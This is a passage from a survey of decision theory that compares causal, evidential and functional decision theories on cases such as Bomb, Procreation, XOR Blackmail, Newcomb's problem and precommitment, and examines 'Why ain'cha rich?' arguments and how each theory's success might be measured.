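output "don't": 0.1 × 100 = 10

so you should have the child. But you already exist, and from where you stand the choice is between 60 and 100.

Two ideas that agree about the cases that shaped these theories disagree about Procreation. It is like the chewing gum problem according to Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick, because you can't make a resolution before you are conceived, but it is like Newcomb's problem in FDT's graph, because your father computed the same function as you. A defender who justifies one-boxing by the benefits of being a one-boxer can't justify having the child in the same way, since your character had no effect on your father.

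One commenter on Schwarz's essay objected that the story is impossible, because if each father must choose as his son does, every ancestor needs the same reason for having a child, and the chain can never start. Schwarz answered that he meant the match to be likely, not certain. Heighn, who defends FDT, objects that the case is unfair because the father follows FDT by stipulation, so only FDT's followers face a difficulty.

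Another example avoids this objection because it doesn't mention a theory. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the pseudonymous critic omnizoid imagines a being that creates a person only if it predicts that the person will cut off their own legs. You would rather keep your legs, but you would rather lose them than not exist. Heighn accepts that FDT's followers would cut off their legs, arguing that their decision procedure also made the decision in the creator's head. The critic replies that once you exist, nothing you do can prevent your creation.

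### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known case of this kind. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she had predicted you would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you are happy, and nobody will predict you again.

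CDT and EDT recommend Right. To see why FDT recommends Left, let D be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death. Before the prediction, the expected losses are

take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

take Right: $100

so Left is the better policy unless D is greater than $10²⁶. The world economy would take roughly a trillion years to produce that much at its present rate. If D were $1 billion, Left would cost a tiny fraction of a cent on average. People accept much larger risks of death to save much less than $100.

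But you can see the bomb, so you know you will lose D if you take Left and $100 if you take Right. No later predictor will respond to your choice, and nobody else will benefit from it. MacAskill thinks the verdict that you should take Left is worse than any that CDT or EDT gives, and that it violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings the most. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and says that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well.

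FDT already violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where following it means leaving a visible $1,000 behind. Bomb has much the same structure but a far worse outcome. Someone who accepts the first verdict but is horrified by the second has to explain why the size of the loss matters when the chance of suffering it is so small.

Demski replies that the principle assumes the point at issue, because it tells you to evaluate an act by what you now know, while defenders of UDT and FDT want to evaluate policies by the original probabilities. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and should judge them by how they do across all the ways it could turn out. MacAskill specifies the predictor's error rate, so his problem includes the overwhelmingly likely outcome in which people who would take Left find no bomb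 and save $100. Demski compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational.

The comparison leaves out what makes Bomb difficult. The gambler has nothing left to decide, whereas you can still pay $100 and live. Demski is right that Guaranteed Payoffs can't serve as a neutral premise against a theory that evaluates policies, but his own standard isn't neutral either. Guaranteed Payoffs also has some independent support, because everyone, including defenders of FDT, follows it when no predictors or copies are involved. Rejecting it is a real drawback that the theory's advantages elsewhere would have to outweigh.

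Wei Dai noticed that the story leaves open what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, UDT recommends taking Left when the box is empty and Right when you can see a bomb, which is what everybody wants. The calculation above assumes the simulation saw the bomb too. In that case, Dai thinks, you can't be sure you aren't the simulation. A selfish person could reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation, and that she should take Right in case she is real. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. Dai concludes that a version of MacAskill's argument works against UDT as a theory for human beings, who are plausibly selfish in this way.

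### Bad cases for CDT and EDT

A theory's bad verdicts count against it only in comparison with those of its rivals. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which city you will be in, and CDT can permit you to pay to flee to Aleppo when you know that you will die there. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes the problem clearer with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You value your life at $1,000, and fleeing is now free. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, and let it decide where you go. The coin raises your chance of living from zero to 50%.

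CDT advises against buying. If p is your probability that Death is in Damascus, then

U(stay) = (1 − p) × $1,000

U(flee) = p × $1,000

U(coin) = 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499

and whatever p is, either staying or fleeing is worth at least $500. EDT and FDT recommend the coin.

In another variation you can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is expensive, but if you die there you get to talk to the gods. The net payoffs in dollars are

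| | Death expects Aleppo | Death expects Damascus | Death expects Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, so no standard version of CDT lets you climb. Since Death is always right, climbers get $500 and everyone else gets nothing. Levinstein and Soares regard this as a decisive counterexample, but it is familiar to two-boxers, because people who choose the dominated act in Newcomb's problem also do better. The random coin is more troubling for CDT, because neither city dominates it.

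The philosopher Andy Egan published other counterexamples in 2007. In one, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without them, but you are quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and you don't want to die. Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to you, dying is worth −100, and you think there is a 5% chance that you are a psychopath. Then

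U(press) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

and CDT seems to recommend pressing, although pressing would be strong evidence that you are about to kill yourself. Joyce's version of CDT makes you take that evidence into account while you deliberate. Pressing stops looking attractive once your probability of being a psychopath passes 1/11, and you end up fairly confident that you won't press. Levinstein and Soares accept that this is close to the right answer.

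EDT's worst case may be XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes to say that she has sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: either you have no termites and will pay her $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. Under EDT you pay, because paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound. If the chance of termites is 1%, the expected losses before any letter arrives are

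pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

don't pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Payers have termites just as often as refusers do. Being a payer affects only when someone receives letters. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT, because an EDT agent who knows her own mind perfectly still pays. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
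| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| $1,000 blackmail, very reliable blackmailer | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Procreation | No child | No child | Child |
| Bomb | Right | Right | Left |
| Random coin | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| Olympus | Don't climb | Climb | Climb |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

FDT disagrees with both older theories only in the first five cases. In each of these, FDT treats something you already know, such as that the box is full or that you exist, as depending on your choice. FDT gives the more attractive answer in all of the last three cases, but its supporters devised or selected those cases, just as its critics devised Procreation and Bomb.

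### Signs of rationalisation

One warning sign is that someone chose the verdict before deriving it. Yudkowsky openly wants a procedure that ends up "maximally rewarded" on problems like Newcomb's. But older theories have a similar history. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed a standard version of EDT, thought it gave bad advice when it told prisoners to stay silent because their choices were evidence about each other's. As Sobel explains, Jeffrey tried requiring a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it would still look best supposing you had finally decided on it. This gave the verdict he wanted, that each prisoner should confess. Then Bas van Fraassen described a version in which whatever might stop you from carrying out your decision would probably stop the other prisoner too. The rule recommends silence in that version, and Jeffrey conceded that it had failed. Although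 he had started from the verdict, he had stated the rule precisely enough for someone else to find a case where it failed.

People on both sides also choose cases that favor their view. To show that rational people can do badly, omnizoid imagines roving bands who beat up followers of FDT. The example proves only that point, and anyone could write the same story about CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares list the smoking lesion in their abstract as a problem where FDT does better than EDT, but then advise philosophers to abandon the problem.

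Changing a case's stipulations after a bad result is also suspicious. In Joyce's Murder Lesion case, you can shoot at a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people much more likely to shoot but certain to miss. Two thirds of those who shoot have it, so shooters average about −17. Levinstein and Soares criticise CDT because its followers would sometimes shoot. But on the obvious graph, FDT gives the same answer as CDT. They reject that graph because a lesion can't alter the output of a fixed function, and they add that some people have hard-wired algorithms that override FDT's advice. FDT now recommends shooting every time. Levinstein and Soares endorse this and blame any poor results on factors outside FDT's control. Their addition is reasonable in itself, since Joyce didn't say how a lesion would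 affect someone who follows a fixed procedure, but they don't excuse CDT's poor results in the same way.

Finally, people tend to trust an intuition only when it supports their own view. Schwarz relies on intuition when he calls it insane to refuse a blackmailer's demand for $1. Yet he knows of no case in which CDT, "properly spelled out", goes wrong, although many people would surely pay $1 for an even chance of escaping Death. (He has argued separately for CDT's verdict on that case.) Levinstein and Soares expect some readers to feel tempted to pay in XOR Blackmail, and hope the temptation will fade once those readers see how FDT handles the case. Causal theorists likewise hope that one-boxers will lose the temptation to one-box once they see how CDT handles Newcomb's problem.

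## Measuring whether agents who follow the theory do better

Defenders of TDT and FDT often say that their agents "win", meaning that they end up with more money or utility than agents who follow CDT or EDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists make claims like this without defining what it is for a theory to perform well. The definition matters because the same results can favour either side. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is right 99% of the time about each group:

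| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |
| Average over everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers do far better overall, but two-boxers do $1,000 better in each of the first two rows. Who wins depends on which population you consider (everyone who plays, or only people with the same amount in the opaque box), what you hold constant (the predictor's accuracy or the contents of the box), and whether you compare acts, dispositions or whole theories. For example, taking the second box gains you $1,000, but being disposed to take it costs you $979,000 on average if the predictor can detect the disposition.

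### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Behind the taunt is an argument, which Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call the best-known one for EDT. Their version runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
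3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.
5. So it is rational to take one box.

Two-boxers accept the first premise if the average is over everyone who plays, but they reject the step to the conclusion. David Lewis gave the standard reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the room when they chose. They are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Yudkowsky illustrates the causal theorists' view by saying that the sky would still be blue even if a superintelligence paid a million dollars to everyone who believed it was green.

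Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor *could* reward irrational choices. He concluded, with regret, that they need not. Imagine a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make whichever choice EDT calls irrational. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing when

P(million | one box) > P(million | both boxes) + 0.001

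and recommends two-boxing when the inequality is reversed. If EDT recommends one-boxing, the predictor rewards two-boxers, so the left side is close to 0 and the right side is above 1, which contradicts the inequality. If EDT recommends two-boxing, he rewards one-boxers, and the reversed inequality fails in the same way. If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and he never leaves the million, but then the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.001. The story is impossible. As soon as you expect a choice to be richly rewarded, EDT recommends it.

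Unlike a causal theorist, a follower of EDT can never choose while knowing that the other choice is the one that comes with riches. Lewis called the dispute between the two theories a standoff.

### Unequal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports Lewis's reply with a case about eye colour. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you have blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. You know your own eye colour. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes only the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both, so Blue soon has far more money. But Blue leaves $1,000 behind every time, and Green could not have done better. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem succeed for the same kind of reason. If the predictor uses a brain scan, people with a certain neural property get better opportunities, and they also tend to take one box.

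One-boxers can point out that nobody could change their eye colour by choosing differently, while the predictor is supposed to foresee the choice itself. Both sides can agree that people deserve credit only for what their decisions make a difference to. They disagree about whether a decision makes a difference only to what it causes, or also to what it is evidence for.

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, describes the deadlock as a disagreement about when two people face the same choice. Causal theorists say they do only if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, requires only that they have the same information. Defenders of FDT go further and compare people who see a full box with people who see an empty one, as long as both entered the same game. Schwarz holds the causal view but admits he has no neutral argument for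 it, and he thinks the other two sides have none either.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) uses a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer to look for a connection between rationality and wealth that a causal theorist could accept. The two-boxer first says that a choice is irrational if, in the circumstances you expect given that choice, you would have done better by choosing the alternative. This makes one-boxing irrational but fails in another game. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects you not to open. Whichever door you open, you win $20 on average and would have won $80 on average with the other, so both choices would be irrational.

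The two-boxer therefore compares how much each choice wastes. Choosing either door wastes $60, so either is permissible. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing wastes the smaller prize and two-boxing wastes nothing. On this view, your rationality shows in how much wealth your choice creates, not in how much you end up with.

Gallow uses two envelopes to show a drawback of this view. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor with 90% accuracy expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise.

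| | Average winnings | Average from the other envelope | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

The rule recommends X, although people who take X win half as much as people who take Y. Two-boxers accept this and say that people can predictably do worse because they are rational. Anyone who accepts this is no longer judging a theory by how much its followers win.

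### Cases where EDT does worse

If people who do well on average are choosing rationally, then EDT should also do well outside Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius proposed a case where it seems not to. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win or lose. If you are going to win, $2 is better than $1, and if you are going to lose, −$1 is better than −$2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox either way, and its followers lose 70 cents a game on average:

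0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Arntzenius argued that CDT's followers bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents.

Ahmed and Price reply that this average covers the wrong population. As Wells explains, people who bet on the Red Sox do better among those told they will win their bets, and also among those told they will lose. Before the announcement, the Yankees are the better bet, but EDT also recommends them then. The reply is correct if you should compare people with the same information. But Ahmed and Price group the bettors by what they were told and ignore the overall average, much as two-boxers compare only people with the same amount in the opaque box.

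Ahmed and Price also call the example subtly incoherent. One problem is that a bettor could resolve to back the Red Sox if told he will win and the Yankees if told he will lose. Then, if the Yankees are going to win, whatever the predictor tells him will be false.

Wells's own case has no announcement. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets you nothing extra. A predictor has guessed which you will do and set a light. He turned it on if the box holds the cheque and he expected you to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and he expected you to pay. In the other two cases, he tossed a coin to set it. You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 not to look.

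Assume that the predictor is never wrong. If you look, the values for EDT are

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 ≈ $2,667 |
| Light off | ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

so its follower pays for the box whatever she sees. With the light on, for instance, paying is evidence that the predictor expected it, and then the light can be on only if the cheque is there. Before looking, she knows that paying $3,000 leaves her with an average of −$2,000, while taking the box for nothing averages $1,000. So she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, and ends up with −$1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it and averages $1,000. The coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque, so Wells concludes that the difference must reflect how rationally people chose.

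Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed also thinks the comparison is unfair because the two people begin with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different evidence about what they will do, so this objection would undermine the original argument too.

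Weatherson has a further example that doesn't depend on what you expect to do later. A player sees a coin land and says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the word but hasn't seen the coin, and guesses how it landed. He has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would say after each result. If the demon has nothing to go on, he guesses at random. The player's winnings, in units of utility, are

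| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT compares the 44 she expects from "Down" with the 34 she expects from "Up", and says "Down". But then her answer always reveals how the coin landed, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT says "Up" both times, so the demon learns nothing about the coin from her answer, and she averages 127. Other versions of CDT differ on what to say after tails.

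The large difference comes from the 400, which plays no part in either theory's reasoning after tails. If it were below 60, EDT would have the higher average, although neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson therefore doesn't count the game against EDT. He concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently use "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments.

He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can use them. The version of FDT that chooses whole policies does well in these examples:

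| Average over everyone who enters | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Wells's light | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Weatherson's game | 127 (Gallow's version) | 42 | 127 |

But FDT could hardly have failed to come first, because it chooses the policy with the highest average over all the ways the problem could turn out, and the table ranks theories by that same average. If the 400 in Weatherson's game were 50, FDT would switch to saying "Down" after tails and would still come first. CDT likewise can't lose to another theory in Newcomb's problem if you hold the contents of the box fixed, and Lewis's proof shows that EDT has a similar guarantee if you compare people by what they expect when they choose. In Bomb, FDT's followers do best if you count everyone who enters, but worst if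 you count only those who see a bomb.

To avoid this circularity, you need to justify your choice of measure without relying on any of the theories. Greene and Sjölander each offer such a justification.

### Decision theory as an experiment

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug. The scientist changes one thing, controls for everything that the change doesn't affect, and records the results. Decision theorists do this in thought experiments and assume that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, so that ignorance and slowness don't distort the results.

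To test whether a theory helps agents do better, you can change either an agent's act or their theory and compare the results. In Newcomb's problem, if you change the act and hold fixed whatever it doesn't cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more, whether or not you can see inside both boxes. If you change the theory before the prediction, theories that recommend one-boxing do better in both versions. EDT recommends taking one box when one is opaque and both when you can see inside both, so its success in the original version "does not generalize". Greene calls theories that aim to succeed in both versions *success-first* theories. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so both tests favour smoking.

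Greene prefers to test theories because it would be odd if being rational were a handicap. People can fail through bad luck, false beliefs or lack of ability, but without these problems, the most rational people should do best. A two-boxer can accept the results of both experiments and still reject this reason, because she thinks the handicap comes from the predictor's rule for filling the box. She also thinks that testing theories shows which one would be useful to have as a decision procedure, rather than which one gives the correct criterion for a right act.

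The approach also supports FDT less than it might seem to. Greene starts the experiment when an agent can first adopt a theory. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have affected it, and Greene says any experiment on such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. FDT makes no exception for early predictions, so its followers would still take one box, and would have the child in Schwarz's Procreation case. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

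### Problems that punish a theory

Any theory does badly where someone punishes its followers, so Yudkowsky limits his claim that TDT succeeds to *decision-determined* problems. In these problems, what you receive depends on what you decide, or would decide, but not on how you reach the decision. Other writers call such problems fair. Greene imposes nearly the same condition, and compares a demon who kills followers of CDT to someone who poisons every patient taking a new flu drug. You couldn't learn from the patients' deaths whether the drug treats flu.

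To test whether this limit is principled or just a way to discard defeats, suppose a mind-reader takes $2,000,000 from anyone who uses FDT and then offers everyone Newcomb's problem. With a 99% accurate predictor, followers of FDT finish with −$1,010,000 on average and followers of EDT with $990,000, even though both groups made the same choice. You can check any problem this way by replacing the agent's theory with another that gives the same decisions. If the payoff changes, the problem is not decision-determined. The check excludes problems that punish people for using CDT or EDT as well as those that punish them for using FDT, and it also excludes problems that reward them for using FDT.

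Newcomb's problem is a fair test because the predictor pays people he expects to take one box, whether they do so because of EDT, FDT or superstition. Greene makes this point against two-boxers who say that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards a predicted act, and two-boxers need a further argument to show that the act is irrational.

Now suppose that the mind-reader instead takes $10,000 from anyone who would hand over $100 in counterfactual mugging. Although only UDT and FDT recommend paying in the standard version, this penalty depends on a decision, and a follower of FDT who knows about it can change hers. Paying is now worth $4,950 − $10,000 = −$5,050 and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses and keeps her money. She couldn't have avoided the first mind-reader's penalty by deciding differently. This difference doesn't depend on whether FDT wins, and it seems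 to be a reason to treat the two cases separately.

Restricting the comparison to decision-determined problems doesn't exclude the cases where FDT gives its worst verdicts, either. Schwarz's version of Procreation is not decision-determined, but Bomb, the blackmail cases and omnizoid's story of the creator are. A defender of FDT can set these cases aside only by choosing the population.

However, restricting the comparison to decision-determined problems also excludes some ordinary situations. For example, a predictor may read a machine that follows a fixed rule better than one that deliberates. What the machine receives then depends partly on how it reached its decision, even though the predictor isn't punishing it for deciding that way. Someone designing a machine to deal with such predictors needs to know how well it will do in those situations, so the claim that "TDT wins on decision-determined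 problems" is too weak for them. They would even have to count a mind-reader who punishes agents for following FDT, if one existed.

### The expected utility of making everyone follow a theory

Sjölander starts from a practical question. Suppose a government could make a whole population follow one decision theory, for instance through education. Which theory should it choose? For each theory d, the measure is

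E(U(d))

the average utility that people would have if all of them followed d.

To calculate this, Sjölander represents a problem as a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and an "error term", which stands for every influence the model leaves out. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. To find what would happen if everyone followed d, you intervene to set the variable for people's decision theory to d. The model also represents each agent's beliefs separately from the facts.

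Sjölander proves three theorems, assuming that people have correct beliefs about whatever quantity they should maximise according to their theory, and that their theory affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

- Under the first assumption, EDT gives everyone the same act, and so does CDT.
- Under both, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT.
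- Under both, *personal decision theory*, which is Sjölander's own proposal, does at least as well as any theory at all. It tells each person to maximise their own utility rather than the population's average.

The second theorem follows from the definition of CDT. If a theory matters only through the act it prescribes, making everyone follow it is the same as making everyone perform that act, and CDT picks the act that would then have the best average. So under these assumptions, a particular theory again maximises the measure by definition.

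The third theorem depends heavily on the definitions. Suppose that 60% of people would be happier smoking and 40% happier not smoking, and score happiness as 1 or 0. Sjölander's version of CDT uses only averages, so everyone smokes and the average score is 0.6. Under personal decision theory, each person does what makes them happier and the average is 1. But assuming correct beliefs means that followers of personal decision theory know for certain how each act would turn out for them, while followers of CDT know only how it would turn out on average. Most causal theorists would let people use what they know about themselves. Sjölander suspects that some authors already meant this.

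In Newcomb's problem the second assumption can fail, because your theory may affect the prediction as well as your act. Let x be the prize in the small box and z the prize in the large one. If the predictor is accurate enough, followers of EDT take one box, while followers of CDT and of personal decision theory take both. Write y(d) for the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when everyone follows d. Then

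E(U(CDT)) = x + z × (1 − y(CDT))

E(U(EDT)) = z × (1 − y(EDT))

Let Δ = y(CDT) − y(EDT), the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction. Subtracting the second line from the first gives x − zΔ, so CDT does better exactly when

Δ < x / z

For prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 the cutoff is 0.001.

| Δ | Theory that does better | By how much |
|---|---|---|
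| 0 | CDT | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | Neither | $0 |
| 0.01 | EDT | $9,000 |
| 0.5 | EDT | $499,000 |
| 0.98 | EDT | $979,000 |

You can't work out Δ from the predictor's track record. The predictor who fills the box only for Scots was right 90% of the time about a population that was half Scottish and half English. But if all of them followed EDT and took one box, not knowing their own nationality, half would still be English and get nothing. The group would average $500,000, whereas followers of CDT would average $501,000. The predictor's accuracy would fall to 50%, because nationality would no longer be correlated with choice. A predictor who scanned people's brains might start with the same 90% record and remain just as accurate after the change. In that case Δ would be 0.8, and followers of EDT would average $799,000 more than followers of CDT.

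Which theory does better depends on what the prediction responds to, which is a factual question. Sjölander suggests that a prediction based on age, sex or education wouldn't respond to a change of theory, while one based on eye movements, body language or brain activity might. One-boxers and two-boxers could agree on an experiment to find out.

Comparing how well agents do under different theories would still rely on several assumptions. One is that two theories lead to the same predictions if they prescribe the same act for everyone. This is close to Yudkowsky's requirement that a problem be decision-determined. Under this assumption, every theory that always recommends one-boxing gets the same score, so Newcomb's problem can't show that FDT is better than EDT.

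Followers of FDT could gain an advantage by one-boxing when Δ is large and two-boxing when it is small, and they would probably do this in the case of the Scots and the English. But a predictor might rely on eye movements that vary with a person's theory, without modelling the person's reasoning. Δ could then be large, but it is unclear whether FDT's graph would have an arrow to the prediction. If it had none, followers of FDT would two-box and do much worse than followers of EDT.

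The result for CDT and EDT also covers only theories that give everyone a definite act. Sjölander considers theories that tell people to two-box with some probability p. If q(p) is the resulting chance of a two-box prediction, the average is

x × p + z × (1 − q(p))

and the best p may lie between 0 and 1, where the slope of q equals x / z. If q(p) were p², for example, the best p would be 0.0005, and people would average 25 cents more than if they always took one box.

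The most important assumption in Sjölander's model is that the government acts before the predictor does, like the causal theorist who builds a one-boxing machine before the inspection. Two-boxers can therefore accept every figure in the table and still think that someone facing the boxes should take both. If the government acts after the predictor has filled the boxes, Δ is zero however good the predictor is, and CDT does better.

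## Checking whether an older theory with commitments does the same work

People have little need of a new decision theory if they can get the results of TDT, UDT or FDT by adding something simple to an older one, such as a way of binding themselves, a rule for keeping to plans, or different preferences. For example, a government that follows CDT could have reason to raise its citizens as one-boxers, and an individual who follows CDT could have reason to turn herself into one.

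### Binding yourself before the prediction

A CDT agent who can irrevocably commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her will do so, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to make this commitment.

Yudkowsky uses this to argue against CDT. He calls a decision algorithm *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent running it would prefer a different one. A CDT agent that can edit its own code and expects to face Newcomb's problem will add an exception telling it to take one box. Before drinking Newcomb's Soda, an EDT agent would likewise bind itself to eat vanilla ice cream. Yudkowsky concludes that on a large class of problems, both kinds of agent would choose to imitate a TDT agent if they could.

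Defenders of CDT can also use this argument to reply that if a CDT agent can get a TDT agent's winnings by editing itself, nobody has to accept TDT to get them.

An agent may want to rewrite itself even when nothing is wrong with its decision theory, as Yudkowsky shows with a case called the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence that can read your thoughts will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. Taking that box in order to save her doesn't count, since you would then be choosing by consequences. An agent that could edit its code should add an exception for this occasion, but that doesn't make alphabetical order a better guide than expected utility. Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only in decision-determined problems, such as Newcomb's.

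He also concedes that a CDT agent that prefers the patched algorithm to its own might prefer some third algorithm to both. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an encyclopedia entry, is named after the successor that a CDT agent would write. This successor differs from a TDT agent, because a CDT agent values a rewrite only for what the rewrite causes. Suppose one predictor scanned the agent last week, another will scan it tomorrow, and both are 99% accurate about what it will eventually do. The agent can rewrite itself today. Its average winnings are

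| | Scanned last week | Scanned tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, no rewrite | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT, rewritten today | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| TDT throughout | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The rewritten agent takes both of last week's boxes because nothing it does today can change what is in them. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) gives an extreme case, in which the predictor acts before the agent is born, so a CDT agent has no chance to bind itself in time.

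Binding helps an EDT agent more than a CDT agent. For EDT, a commitment doesn't have to cause the prediction, so it can come after the predictor has acted, as long as the agent hasn't yet seen the result. Meacham points out that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before it looked inside. In XOR Blackmail, it would also bind itself, before any letter arrived, to refuse to pay.

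### Whether inability to bind yourself is an excuse

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the standard theories in 2004 with a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses 10 units by being expelled from Eden.

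No single piece determines whether Eve takes infinitely many, so each one is worth taking. She takes them all, gaining 1 from the apple but losing 10 by being expelled from Eden, for a total of −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve reasons correctly and merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself.

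Meacham calls the general version of this defence the *Binding Principle*, which says that if a theory has bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it. He rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem, so the fact that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself doesn't help her when she can't. Similarly, a random coin would give someone in Death in Damascus an even chance of living, but this is no help to a person who doesn't have one. The excuse would be reasonable if no rule could help people who can't bind themselves, but philosophers have proposed several that would.

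### Keeping to a plan when nothing forces you

David Gauthier's rule is *constrained maximisation*. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and treats everyone else as an ordinary maximiser would.

With the prison terms used earlier, suppose you know that the other prisoner is a constrained maximiser, and she reads your disposition correctly with probability r. If you share it, you stay silent. She also stays silent if she reads you correctly, and otherwise confesses. If you are an ordinary maximiser, you confess, and she does so too if she reads you correctly. Your expected sentences are

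constrained maximiser: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 10 = 10 − 9r years

ordinary maximiser: r × 5 + (1 − r) × 0 = 5r years

so the constrained disposition is better when r is above 5/7. These are the formulas that TDT gave for an imperfect twin, but here r measures how well people read each other, and your disposition influences the other prisoner in an ordinary causal way. A causal theorist can accept the calculation as a reason to acquire the disposition. Gauthier also claims that acting on it is rational, and a causal theorist rejects this.

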